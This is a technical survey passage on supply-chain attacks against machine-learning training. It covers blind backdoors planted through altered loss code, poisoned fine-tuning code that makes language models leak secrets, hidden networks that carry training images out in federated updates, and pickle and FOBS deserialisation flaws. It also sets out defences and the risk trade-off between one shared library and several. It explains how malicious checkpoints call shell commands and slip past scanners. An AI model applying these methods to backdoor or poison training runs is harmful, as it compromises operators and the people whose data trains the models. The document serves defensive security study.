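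Some federations also use random numbers as noise, which they add to local updates or to their average to prevent anyone from reconstructing a client's data. This fails if somebody can predict the noise. In TensorFlow Federated, the default seed for the noise in the average came from the server's clock. A client that could narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window would have about 10 million possible seeds, few enough to test offline, and could then subtract the noise. This weakness is in the design and needs no malicious release, but an attacker could introduce the same weakness on purpose, and it would look like a careless mistake.

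The paper gives little experimental evidence of harm, however. Its only implemented attack draws the starting parameters from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, to test whether RNGGuard would detect the change, which it did. The paper reports no accuracy for a model trained with the tampered function. It also tests no attack in a federation, although it installs RNGGuard on the federated platform FedML-AI.

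RNGGuard slows training and can miss attacks. Its simpler mode, which enforces safe settings, lengthened one epoch from 15 seconds to 22, and its statistical tests lengthened it to 132. Those tests check whether numbers follow the expected distribution, so a sequence whose seed the attacker knows can pass them. A malicious loader could also draw valid random numbers but still sort the examples. RNGGuard has to load before the libraries it protects, but malware like that in the LiteLLM attack could load before RNGGuard, because its .pth file ran before any training script.

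### A hidden task in the loss

Research on code poisoning goes back to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering only the code that computes the loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. This fits a malicious library release well, since its publisher has little idea who will install it.

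For each batch, the altered code computes the normal loss on the main task, $\ell_m$. It then makes copies of the examples, adds the trigger, gives them the labels that the attacker wants and computes a second loss, $\ell_h$, for this hidden task. The code returns a weighted sum of the two:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_m + \alpha_1\, \ell_h, \qquad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1, \quad \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0$$

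The rest of the training code is unmodified. It computes a correct gradient of this sum and applies it as usual.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. With too much weight on the hidden task, the model gets worse at its real job and the owner may notice, while too little leaves the backdoor unlearned. The right balance depends on the model and the data, which a blind attacker can't see. So the code chooses the weights during training, with a method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. If $g_m$ and $g_h$ are the gradients of the two losses, it picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

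$$\min_{\alpha_0,\, \alpha_1} \left\lVert \alpha_0\, g_m + \alpha_1\, g_h \right\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_m = (2, 0)$ and $g_h = (0, 1)$. The shortest combination has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and equals $(0.4, 0.8)$. A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the main loss would fall four times as fast as the hidden one. The method therefore prevents the task with the larger gradient from dominating the update.

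Sometimes no step can help both tasks. In the one-parameter model, a main label of 2 and a hidden label of $-2$ give gradients of $-1$ and 3, and the shortest combination is zero. A large network can usually avoid this conflict because the trigger lets it treat the two cases differently.

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The trigger was a nine-pixel pattern, and the attacker's chosen label was "hen". The model classified 65.3% of normal images correctly, the same as without the attack, and labelled 99% of images with the trigger "hen". When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead trained an existing model further, a single-pixel trigger also worked on 99% of images, and accuracy on normal images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

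Hidden tasks can be more elaborate than a fixed wrong answer. One model learned to count the faces in a photograph and, when one pixel was switched off, to identify four particular people. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, while its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. Another model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, learned to rate reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, with 98% accuracy on that task. Anyone who wrote the name in a review would trigger this behaviour, so the attacker didn't have to alter any reviews.

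Choosing the weights during training helped, but perhaps less than expected. In a test with two hidden tasks, a model that read two-digit numbers scored 96.0% on its main task and about 95% on each hidden task when the weights were chosen this way. With equal fixed weights, it scored 94.5% on the main task and 93% to 94% on the hidden tasks, so a much cruder attack would have worked nearly as well in this test.

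The attack slows training because each attacked batch needs an extra run through the model for the hidden loss, and setting the weights takes two further gradient calculations. An attacker can reduce the slowdown by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning, or by attacking only a tenth of the batches. Existing tests were unlikely to catch the altered code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the loss tests in three popular PyTorch projects checked the loss's shape but never its value.

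As a defence, they propose recording the sequence of operations that should produce the loss and comparing it with the real sequence at every step. The hidden task needs extra operations, so the comparison would reveal it. But the defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious Python package can change other code too, so it could also overwrite the comparison.

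An attacker can also interfere with the gradient without directly changing the reported loss. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that does this through model code, the Python files that accompany some downloaded models. While the victim fine-tunes a language model on private data, the code adds gradients that train the model to leak secrets from that data. With the attack, training took 13.8% longer and used 0.55% more graphics memory. Verifying the installed packages would not stop the attack, because the code uses only operations that training is allowed to perform.

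Both studies trained models centrally. In federated training, averaging in honest clients' updates might weaken a hidden task that only one client had learned, but neither study measured this.

### Private images inside a local update

Hospitals consider joining a federation largely because their data stays with them. Gong and colleagues altered the clients' training code so that their updates leak the training data. The altered code hides a second, smaller network inside the model by reusing every other parameter of the original, so the model the client sends has the usual structure and size.

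The hidden network is trained to memorise the training images, so that it takes a number as input and outputs the image with that number. The altered code alternates between training the real model on its normal task and training the shared parameters to reproduce the images. When the update arrives, the server picks out the same parameters, rebuilds the hidden network and feeds in the numbers one by one to recover the images. The model in the experiments, ResNet-18, has ample capacity for this, with about 11 million parameters compared with about 1.6 million pixel values in 512 CIFAR-10 images.

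Plain counting makes poor input because neighbouring numbers are too similar for the network to distinguish. Gong and colleagues instead write each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers. The number 49 is $34 + 13 + 2$, so its code has a 1 in the positions for 34, 13 and 2 and a 0 everywhere else. For larger images, they cut each picture into blocks and number the blocks too.

The test used 20 clients that held uneven shares of the data. Under federated averaging, each client trained for ten passes before sending its parameters. On CIFAR-10, the server recovered every image it targeted, with the number of targets ranging from 16 to 512. The copies were almost perfect for up to 128 images. At 512, they were recognisable but degraded, scoring 0.785 on a standard similarity measure on which identical images score 1. On CIFAR-100, the server recovered about 506 of 512 targeted images. The attack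 also worked when clients sent gradients after a single batch, recovering all 64 targeted photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

Adding noise to the gradients gave uneven protection. At the strongest noise level Gong and colleagues tried, the server still recovered about 431 of 512 CIFAR-10 images but only about 14 of 32 CelebA photographs.

The extra work also lengthens training. For a client with 4,000 images, normal training took 32.8 seconds, and memorising 512 of them added 19.2 seconds, or 59%. Gong and colleagues argue that this makes the theft less detectable. That seems optimistic, since a client that knew how long a round normally takes would have good reason to investigate. A client without that baseline might not notice, because the loss rises only slightly in the first round and then falls as usual.

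Restricting outgoing connections would not prevent this theft. If a hospital allowed its training machine to contact only the federation's server, an ordinary credential stealer could not send anything to its owner, but the images would still leave in the local update.

The attacker in these experiments was the server, which supplied the training code and read the results. Gong and colleagues mention third-party libraries as another way to deliver the code but do not test one. An outsider who tampered with a library on PyPI would normally have no access to a hospital's updates, so they would also need to compromise the server or get the parameters some other way. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) assumes an attacker more like this outsider, who distributes malicious training tools through GitHub, Docker or Python packages and hides private data in the parameters of the resulting models.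 Its threat model includes federated learning and the open release of trained models, which would give the attacker the parameters without a break-in.

Many federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Adding 20 clients' parameters together would scramble the hidden networks. Gong and colleagues suggest that malicious code could get round this in federations that save bandwidth by sending only part of each update. These federations share a list of parameters to leave out, and the code could alter the list to expose one client's contribution. They report no measurements of how well this works.

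## Deserialisation of checkpoints and training messages

A training machine deserialises data that other machines wrote, such as a saved model at the start of a run or, in a federation, the parameters that arrive in every round. Some formats let whoever wrote the data run code on the machine that reads it, even if every library on that machine is genuine. Switching to a safer format prevents this, but a deserialisation library that someone has tampered with can still return the wrong numbers from a file in a safe format.

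### How loading a pickle can run code

Pickle can save almost any Python object because a pickle file is a small program for rebuilding one. Python contains an interpreter that runs these programs one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction works on the top few items. Many instructions only push plain values such as numbers and strings. Others import a Python function or class by name, and the REDUCE instruction calls a function from the stack with arguments that also come from the file. When the program ends, the item on top of the stack becomes the loaded object.

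Pickle needs function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt just by copying values. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and some arguments (Kellas, Li et al., *PICKLEBALL*, 2025). Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and calls the function when somebody loads the file. The standard loader doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding an object. An attacker can therefore write a file that names `os.system`, which comes with every Python installation and runs shell commands.

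| Step | Ordinary checkpoint | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Import a function by name | PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor | `os.system` |
| Push the arguments | The tensor's data, shape and layout | A shell command |
| Call the function | Returns a tensor | Runs the command |
| Stop | The user's program receives the model | The user's program receives whatever the attacker chose |

A malicious file can also discard the command's result and then build a working model, so the user gets the model they expected. Inspecting the model after loading it is too late, because the command has already run.

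Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, but pickle is still common in machine learning. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% offered their models in no other format. Together, repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month.

### Where training machines deserialise data

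A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, often with the optimiser's state, from which a training run can resume. According to *Serialization semantics* in the PyTorch documentation, PyTorch's save function writes an archive that stores the tensors' numbers in separate entries, along with a pickle program, `data.pkl`, that puts them together. Loading a checkpoint can therefore run code even if the file consists almost entirely of plain numbers.

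Workers in a cluster often load the same checkpoint from shared storage. An attacker who can write to that storage could run code on every worker that loads the file, which gives them far more control than replacing the saved model with a worse one. Training toolkits built on PyTorch can also have this weakness. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in how NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building large models, read checkpoints. NVIDIA learned of the flaw in February 2026, and the public advisory followed in July.

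Gradients don't need pickle, since an all-reduce sends them as plain arrays of numbers. But workers sometimes exchange other data, such as settings or lists of files, and PyTorch's communication module has functions for sending arbitrary Python objects. The module's source code, *distributed_c10d*, uses Python's standard pickle classes. The developers of MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, warn that their function for broadcasting objects also relies on pickle and that a malicious object can trigger system commands.

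PyTorch also offers remote procedure calls, in which one machine runs a function on another and gets the result back. OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (June 2024) described how a worker could send the master node a serialised function that ran arbitrary commands there, but OSV withdrew the record in October. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* classes a similar report, about a feature called RemoteModule, as a non-issue because PyTorch's documentation restricts the feature to internal communication.

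PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that the library's distributed features omit authorisation and encryption for speed. They "accept connections from anywhere, and execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Anyone who can reach the program over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started it. The developers do not count this as a vulnerability because they did not intend the features for untrusted networks.

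That position is reasonable for a sealed cluster run by one operator, but it makes the network perimeter the main protection. Attackers who compromise one worker, perhaps through a package installed only on that machine, can probably reach all the others. An auditor who searches only for open vulnerability records could miss this risk because the relevant records are withdrawn or marked as unimportant. These features are also unsuitable for directly connecting hospitals' machines in a federation.

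In a federation, the server deserialises local updates from clients. The clients deserialise the model and job description that the server sends, and the job description often includes code by design.

### How one client can take over a federation

Suppose an attacker has compromised a library at the smallest hospital in the earlier example, whose updates have a weight of only 0.1 in the average. The library runs on the hospital's machine and can use its credentials, so it can connect to the federation's server as the hospital. Instead of a local update, it sends a message that makes the server's deserialiser run a command.

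The server has to deserialise a message before it can inspect the numbers inside, so any rule for detecting or limiting bad updates would run too late to stop an attacker's command hidden in the message. The command runs with the privileges of the program that combines the updates. The attacker can then write the next version of the model directly, without having to outweigh the other hospitals' updates, and can read those updates unless encryption hides them.

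In the next round, the other two hospitals fetch the model from the server. If their deserialiser has the same flaw, the attacker can reply with another malicious message and run code on their machines too. If every hospital takes part in every round, the attacker can reach them all in one round.

Using different drivers, operating systems and training frameworks would not protect the other hospitals. To take part, they have to run software that can parse the federation's messages, which in practice usually means the same messaging library. Even a federation that lets its members choose their own training software can therefore have a common weakness in its messaging layer.

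### NVIDIA FLARE and other federated frameworks

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated training, has had this kind of flaw both with pickle and with the format that replaced it. The vulnerability database Vulners records a 2022 flaw in which FLARE's unsafe use of pickle let an attacker on the network run code without any privileges. NVIDIA's *Serialization*, part of the documentation for version 2.1, explains that the company replaced pickle with its own Flare Object Serializer (FOBS) in messages between server and clients "due to security concerns".

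FOBS uses MessagePack, a format for simple values such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries. MessagePack has no instruction for calling a function. FOBS handles more complicated objects with code called decomposers, as NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* describes. A decomposer breaks an object into simple values before it is sent, and the receiver uses the same decomposer to rebuild it.

To rebuild an object, the receiver needs the name of the object's class and the name of the decomposer to use. FOBS put both names in the message. It checked the decomposer's name against a list of trusted ones but imported the class without checking its name. nvidianz, a FLARE developer, explains in the proposed code change *Fix FOBS deserialization RCE via type_name whitelist* that an authenticated participant could combine a trusted decomposer with any class Python could import, and so run code on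 the aggregation server. The demonstration attack named `subprocess.Popen`, a class that starts another program when instantiated.

The flaw was in FOBS, not MessagePack. FOBS had added back the feature that makes pickle dangerous by letting the sender choose what the receiver imports.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), published on 28 April with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, is almost certainly the public record of the flaw. It doesn't mention class names, but it gives the same component and severity score as the proposed fix. NVIDIA listed that fix in its release notes for version 2.7.2, the version Mend.io's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) advises users to install.

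NVIDIA had tightened FOBS shortly before. According to its *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, that version limited automatic registration to decomposers on an approved list. It also replaced `torch.jit.load`, another unsafe way to load a model, with a loader that uses a tensor-only format. Despite the approved list, class names apparently still went unchecked.

FOBS was still an improvement on pickle, because the 2026 flaw required a participant's credentials while the earlier one required none. This advantage matters less if the attacker enters through a compromised library, which would already have access to a participant's credentials.

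Other federated frameworks have had similar vulnerabilities. vantage6, a platform for analysing data held at several institutions, used pickle by default until version 4 (CVE-2023-23930). A deserialisation flaw in FedML was recorded in 2026 (CVE-2026-5536).

### What safer loading costs

The most dependable protection is a format that cannot express a function call. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, is the best-known example. A safetensors file consists of a header listing each tensor's name, type, shape and position, followed by the tensors' numerical values. In its security policy, PyTorch ranks safetensors as the safest choice but also the most restricted in what it supports.

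Because safetensors stores only tensors, the rest of a checkpoint has to go in other files, which are often pickles. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training arguments, even though the original models used safetensors. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older programs. To get the protection safetensors offers, an operator has to make sure that no program loads these pickle files.

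A federation can use a fixed schema for messages. The receiver's code defines in advance what a message may contain, for example a round number, a count of examples and a list of tensors with known shapes. The sender can fill in the values but can't name a class or a function. This suits local updates well, since the server already has the shape of the model it sent out. However, every new kind of message needs a software change at both ends.

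FOBS has a milder version of this drawback. Developers have to register decomposers for their own types on both the server and the clients. After NVIDIA restricted the class names, it had to extend the list of allowed names for some legitimate uses. For example, it added a type from XGBoost, a popular decision-tree library, so that federated XGBoost jobs could read their messages.

#### Restricted loaders

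A restricted loader reads pickle files but only lets them use approved functions and classes. PyTorch provides one through its `weights_only` option, which has been the default since version 2.6. It allows what ordinary tensors need, along with some other basic types, and refuses to import anything else.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with this option switched on. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, so users of older versions had neither the safe default nor a safe option. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added a warning to their documentation that the option doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks and might not prevent memory corruption. Three months later, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reported a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code.

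The larger practical problem is that people turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would refuse. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. When a load fails, the error message includes instructions for approving the missing function or switching the protection off, with a warning to do so only for trusted files. PyTorch's documentation recommends switching it off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object.

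Some libraries disable PyTorch's restricted loading on the user's behalf. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did so in their own loading function because flair's models need functions outside PyTorch's approved list. A recent version of PyTorch therefore doesn't guarantee that every load on a machine is restricted. Operators can impose the restriction on all calls to PyTorch's loading function by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, but models like flair's will then stop loading until somebody approves the functions they use.

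#### Generated policies and scanners

PickleBall, a tool that Kellas and colleagues built, is meant to avoid this trade-off by making a separate policy for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the class of model that the user expects to load, then following the types of the object's attributes and the functions needed to rebuild them. The resulting policy has two lists, one of functions and classes that a file may import and a shorter one of those it may call.

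PickleBall's analysis can miss imports that a model needs, because Python programs can add attributes to an object at any time. When a file imports something that isn't on the list of allowed imports, PickleBall therefore substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses that placeholder. This lets some models load even though they contain leftover training records that the analysis didn't anticipate.

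Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They compared it with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners. ModelScan searches a file for known dangerous functions, and ModelTracer monitors what a file does while it loads.

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Benign models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
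| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

Scanners cause the fewest compatibility problems, but they detect only known signs of malicious code. ModelTracer, for instance, missed files that read or wrote sensitive data without opening a network connection or starting a program.

Acceptance rates for benign models differed widely between libraries. PyTorch's restricted loader accepted every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall accepted 79.8% of models overall. Of the 51 it refused, 44 came from two generations of YOLO, mostly because their files used inconsistent names for the same classes. It accepted 182 of the 189 models (96%) from other libraries, so an operator who doesn't use YOLO would probably have much less trouble than one would expect from the overall rate.

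The delay PickleBall adds is unlikely to deter users. It took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy and slowed loading by 2.6% on average. However, five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

PickleBall's perfect score on the 84 malicious models is limited evidence of its security, because none of them was designed to get past an approved list. Earlier scanner studies supplied 82 of the models, and the researchers wrote the other two to get past scanners. A determined attacker could look for a harmful combination of the functions PickleBall permits. Its policies allowed files to call at least 61 functions, while models from most of the libraries needed only two. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left the question open.

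They also depend on the library being genuine. PickleBall derives its policy of allowed functions from the library's source code, so a tampered release could presumably add its own functions to that policy. Such a release also would not need a malicious pickle file, because its code runs when a program imports it.

### When someone has tampered with the deserialiser

A tampered deserialiser can alter a model even if the file is in a safe format and has a valid signature. The publisher signs a hash of the file's bytes $b$. The recipient checks the signature and passes $b$ to a parser $D$, which returns the tensors $D(b)$. The signature covers only $b$, so checking it does not detect changes that $D$ makes to the tensors.

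Suppose the last layer of a medical model has one row of weights for "healthy" and one for "disease". A tampered parser, $D'$, halves the second row:

$$D(b) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.5 \\ 0.8 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D'(b) = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a scan that reaches this layer as $(1, 1)$, the genuine weights give "healthy" a score of 1.5 and "disease" a score of 1.7, so the model classifies the scan as disease. With the altered weights, "disease" scores 0.85 and the model classifies the scan as healthy. The file has not changed, and its signature is still valid.

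In a cluster, a tampered parser on the one machine that sends out the starting parameters would give every worker the same wrong model, so comparing the workers' copies would not reveal the error. Further training might gradually correct the wrong parameters, though.

A tampered parser on a federation's server could do more lasting harm because it runs on every update in every round. If it multiplies one row of each local update $\Delta_k$ by a factor $c$, that row of the averaged model moves by only $c$ times the correct amount. With $c = 0$, the row never changes. The server can't detect this by looking for an unusual client, because the parser alters every update in the same way.

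Loading a file, saving it again and comparing the two files is not a reliable test for tampering if the same library does both the loading and the saving. A tampered library that doubles a row of numbers when it loads a model could halve that row when it saves the model, which would reproduce the original numbers exactly.

A better check is to parse the file with two independent implementations. Each one hashes every tensor's name, type, shape and values, and the auditor compares the hashes. Both parsers only copy numbers out of the file, so their results should match to the last bit. Two training runs are harder to compare, because uncompromised software can round differently. In the medical example, the hashes would differ only for the last layer, so the auditor would know where to look.

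The two parsers need to be independent, including in their dependencies, so two packages that call the same underlying library count as one parser. The second parser should also run on a different machine, because a malicious package could overwrite the code that compares the hashes. Safetensors makes this fairly easy, since a basic parser for it is a short program.

The tampered library could still load the tensors correctly during the audit and alter them only in a real training run. To make this harder, the operator can run a few fixed inputs through the model right after the training program loads it and compare the outputs with those from the second machine. In the medical example, the input $(1, 1)$ would produce a score of 0.85 instead of the second machine's 1.7.

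Comparing parsers works poorly for pickle because parsing a file again can run its code again, and even uncompromised parsers disagree. Python includes three: one written in Python, a faster one in C that normally does the loading, and `pickletools`, which lists a file's instructions without executing them. There is no official specification to determine which is right. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated random pickle programs, ran each through all three parsers, and compared the errors and the final contents of the interpreter's memory.

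Applegate and Kellas found 14 discrepancies among three pickle parsers, four of which could help a malicious file get past a scanner. Common scanners read files with `pickletools`, while the victim's machine loads them with one of the other two parsers, so a file can look harmless to the scanner and still run its code when loaded. They reported their findings to the Python Software Foundation, and six fixes had followed by the time of their paper. If two pickle parsers give different results for a checkpoint, the cause may therefore be an ordinary bug. A mismatch between safetensors parsers has far fewer innocent explanations and would be a good reason to stop the run.

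## One shared library or many different ones

Comparing two parsers works because an attacker would have to tamper with both in the same way. An operator could apply the same idea to a whole system by dividing its machines among several training libraries, so that no single malicious release reaches them all. Alternatively, the operator could run every machine on one library and guard it closely. Which is safer depends mostly on how many machines an attacker must compromise.

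### What one library makes easier

Every additional library gives attackers more ways in, because it comes with its own dependencies, maintainers, build scripts and publishing tokens.

With one library, a security team has one set of files to inspect before each release, and one owner decides when machines change version. An owner who delayed new releases by a day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. If a bad release gets through, the same owner can withdraw it everywhere. In a federation of 100 hospitals that choose their own software, somebody would first have to find out which hospitals had installed it.

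Running several libraries also costs money. In the printed debate *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith argues that companies standardise their computers to save on buying, running and maintaining them. He points out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to keep one design defect from grounding the whole fleet. He adds that companies with custom applications would have to develop them for each platform. In training, a team would need a version of its data loader and loss function for every framework, and each version could contain new mistakes.

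### The monoculture argument

Aucsmith was replying to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues compare a network of identical computers to a farm with a single crop. They argue that the Slammer and Nimda worms spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so an attack that worked on one would almost always work on the next.

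Geer and his co-authors distinguish redundancy from diversification. Spare machines protect against random faults, such as a failed disk, but not against an attack that can reach every machine, including the spares. Defending against such an attack requires machines of different kinds. Geer and his co-authors proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

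The argument applies even more strongly to tampered libraries, because a malicious release arrives through ordinary updates and doesn't have to search for vulnerable machines as a worm does. However, the report also contains evidence for central control. The patch that would have stopped Slammer had been available for six months when the worm struck, but many users had not installed it. An owner who controlled updates for every machine could have installed it on all of them.

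Training systems may need a stricter limit than 50%, because methods for tolerating bad machines assume that most machines are good. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), several servers carry out the same requests, and a user accepts an answer once enough of them agree. The method needs at least $3f + 1$ servers to tolerate $f$ faulty ones, so a system of 100 can tolerate 33. Robust aggregation in federated learning often allows more. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives the common assumption as at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ malicious clients out of $n$, or 49 out of 100.

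If one release can compromise every client that runs a library, no library should run on more clients than the number of compromised clients the method tolerates. With 100 clients, the limit of 49 requires at least three libraries, and the limit of 33 requires at least four. Two libraries with 50 clients each would satisfy the rule proposed for Windows, but one bad release could still compromise 50 clients, which is more than either limit allows.

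Castro and Liskov also assume that servers fail independently. For this to hold during an attack, they say each server should run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. Five different training libraries would therefore not be enough if one company installed them all using the same credentials, because someone who stole those credentials could change all five without publishing a malicious release.

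### A hundred clients and five libraries

Suppose a federation has 100 clients with equal amounts of data, and each library has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. A compromised release reaches every client that uses the library. If all 100 clients use the same library, an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling all of them that year and otherwise controls none.

Now divide the clients among five libraries, 20 to each, and assume for the moment that compromises are independent. The chance that attackers compromise exactly $j$ of $k$ libraries, each with probability $p$, is

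$$P(j) = \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

With five libraries, the chance that at least one is compromised is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. The attacker must compromise three libraries to reach a majority of the clients, and the chance of that is about 0.008%. The table also shows ten libraries with 10 clients each.

| Clients the attacker controls in a year | One library | Five libraries | Ten libraries |
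|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| At least 20 | 2% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| At least 40 | 2% | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| More than half | 2% | 0.008% | 0.000001% |
| Expected number | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Using different libraries makes incidents smaller but more frequent, while the expected share of compromised clients stays at 2% in every column. With one library, all clients would be compromised about once in 50 years. With five, an incident would occur about once in ten years and usually affect 20 clients. If every client used a different library, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 87%.

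### Why separate libraries can fail together

The 0.008% figure comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the libraries fail independently. If one shared cause could make many machines fail at once (a common-mode failure), the figure would be far too low.

The best-known test of this kind of assumption comes from research on software reliability. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and accepts the majority's answer. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students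 were told not to discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began.

Knight and Leveson then ran a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

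Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds. More than one, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Separating the programmers did not prevent shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

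Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small problem and originally concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

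*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written in three programming languages by AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. There were 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

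Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but it helped unevenly. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, and two sound programs could outvote it. Groups in which at least two programs shared the common mistake still failed up to 419 times. An operator who uses coding agents to produce five inexpensive versions of a training library should therefore expect protection from one version's unusual faults, but much less from mistakes that several versions share.

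These experiments measured honest mistakes, so they are most relevant to accidental vulnerabilities. For example, the federated frameworks NVIDIA FLARE, vantage6 and FedML have all had deserialisation flaws, even though they are separate products. By contrast, there is no reason to expect malicious code in one library to appear in another unless somebody puts it there. But attackers can choose to target several libraries, and credentials stolen from one project may give them access to another, as happened with Trivy and LiteLLM. Preparing for more than one kind of target is not new, since Nimda could spread through any of five vulnerabilities.

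Even a small chance of a coordinated attack makes majority control much more likely. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that one campaign compromises at least three of the five libraries. The chance of majority control then rises from 0.008% to about 0.11%, or 14 times as much. Nobody could rule this out by watching the libraries for a few years, since the original figure corresponds to one event in about 13,000 years. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments on fault-tolerant software cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

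### Review and the package underneath

The comparison so far understates the case for a shared library because it assumes that nobody uses the time saved by having only one library to inspect. Suppose a central review stops 80% of bad releases. The annual risk for a shared library then falls from 2% to 0.4%, and so does the expected share of compromised clients. An attacker would be 24 times as likely to get into at least one client with five unreviewed libraries as with the reviewed shared one.

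The chance of majority control, however, is still much lower with the five libraries, at 0.008% compared with 0.4%. To match them, the review would have to stop 99.6% of bad releases, which would be hard for any inspection.

This advantage disappears if the five libraries depend on the same package. Aucsmith makes a similar point by analogy with organisms, which differ in many ways but share much of their biochemistry because evolution selected an efficient way of doing each job. Training frameworks likewise often call the same numerical routines. If a numerical package used by all five libraries has its own 1% chance of compromise, there is again a 1% chance that an attacker controls every client.

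A shared library would also need the numerical package, so a fair comparison must include the package in both arrangements. The next table assumes that the package fails independently of the libraries and that reviewing it also stops 80% of bad releases, which cuts its risk to 0.2%.

| Arrangement | At least one client compromised | More than half compromised | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One library, no review | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
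| One library, with library and package reviewed | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Five libraries, no review | 10.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Five libraries, with only the package reviewed | 9.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Once the shared package is taken into account, one reviewed library is safer than five unreviewed ones, even against an attacker who needs a majority. If somebody reviews the package, the five libraries are again safer against that attacker. An operator with several libraries should therefore find the packages they share and inspect those first. Replacing one of the five libraries with another that uses the same package would barely change the risk of total compromise.

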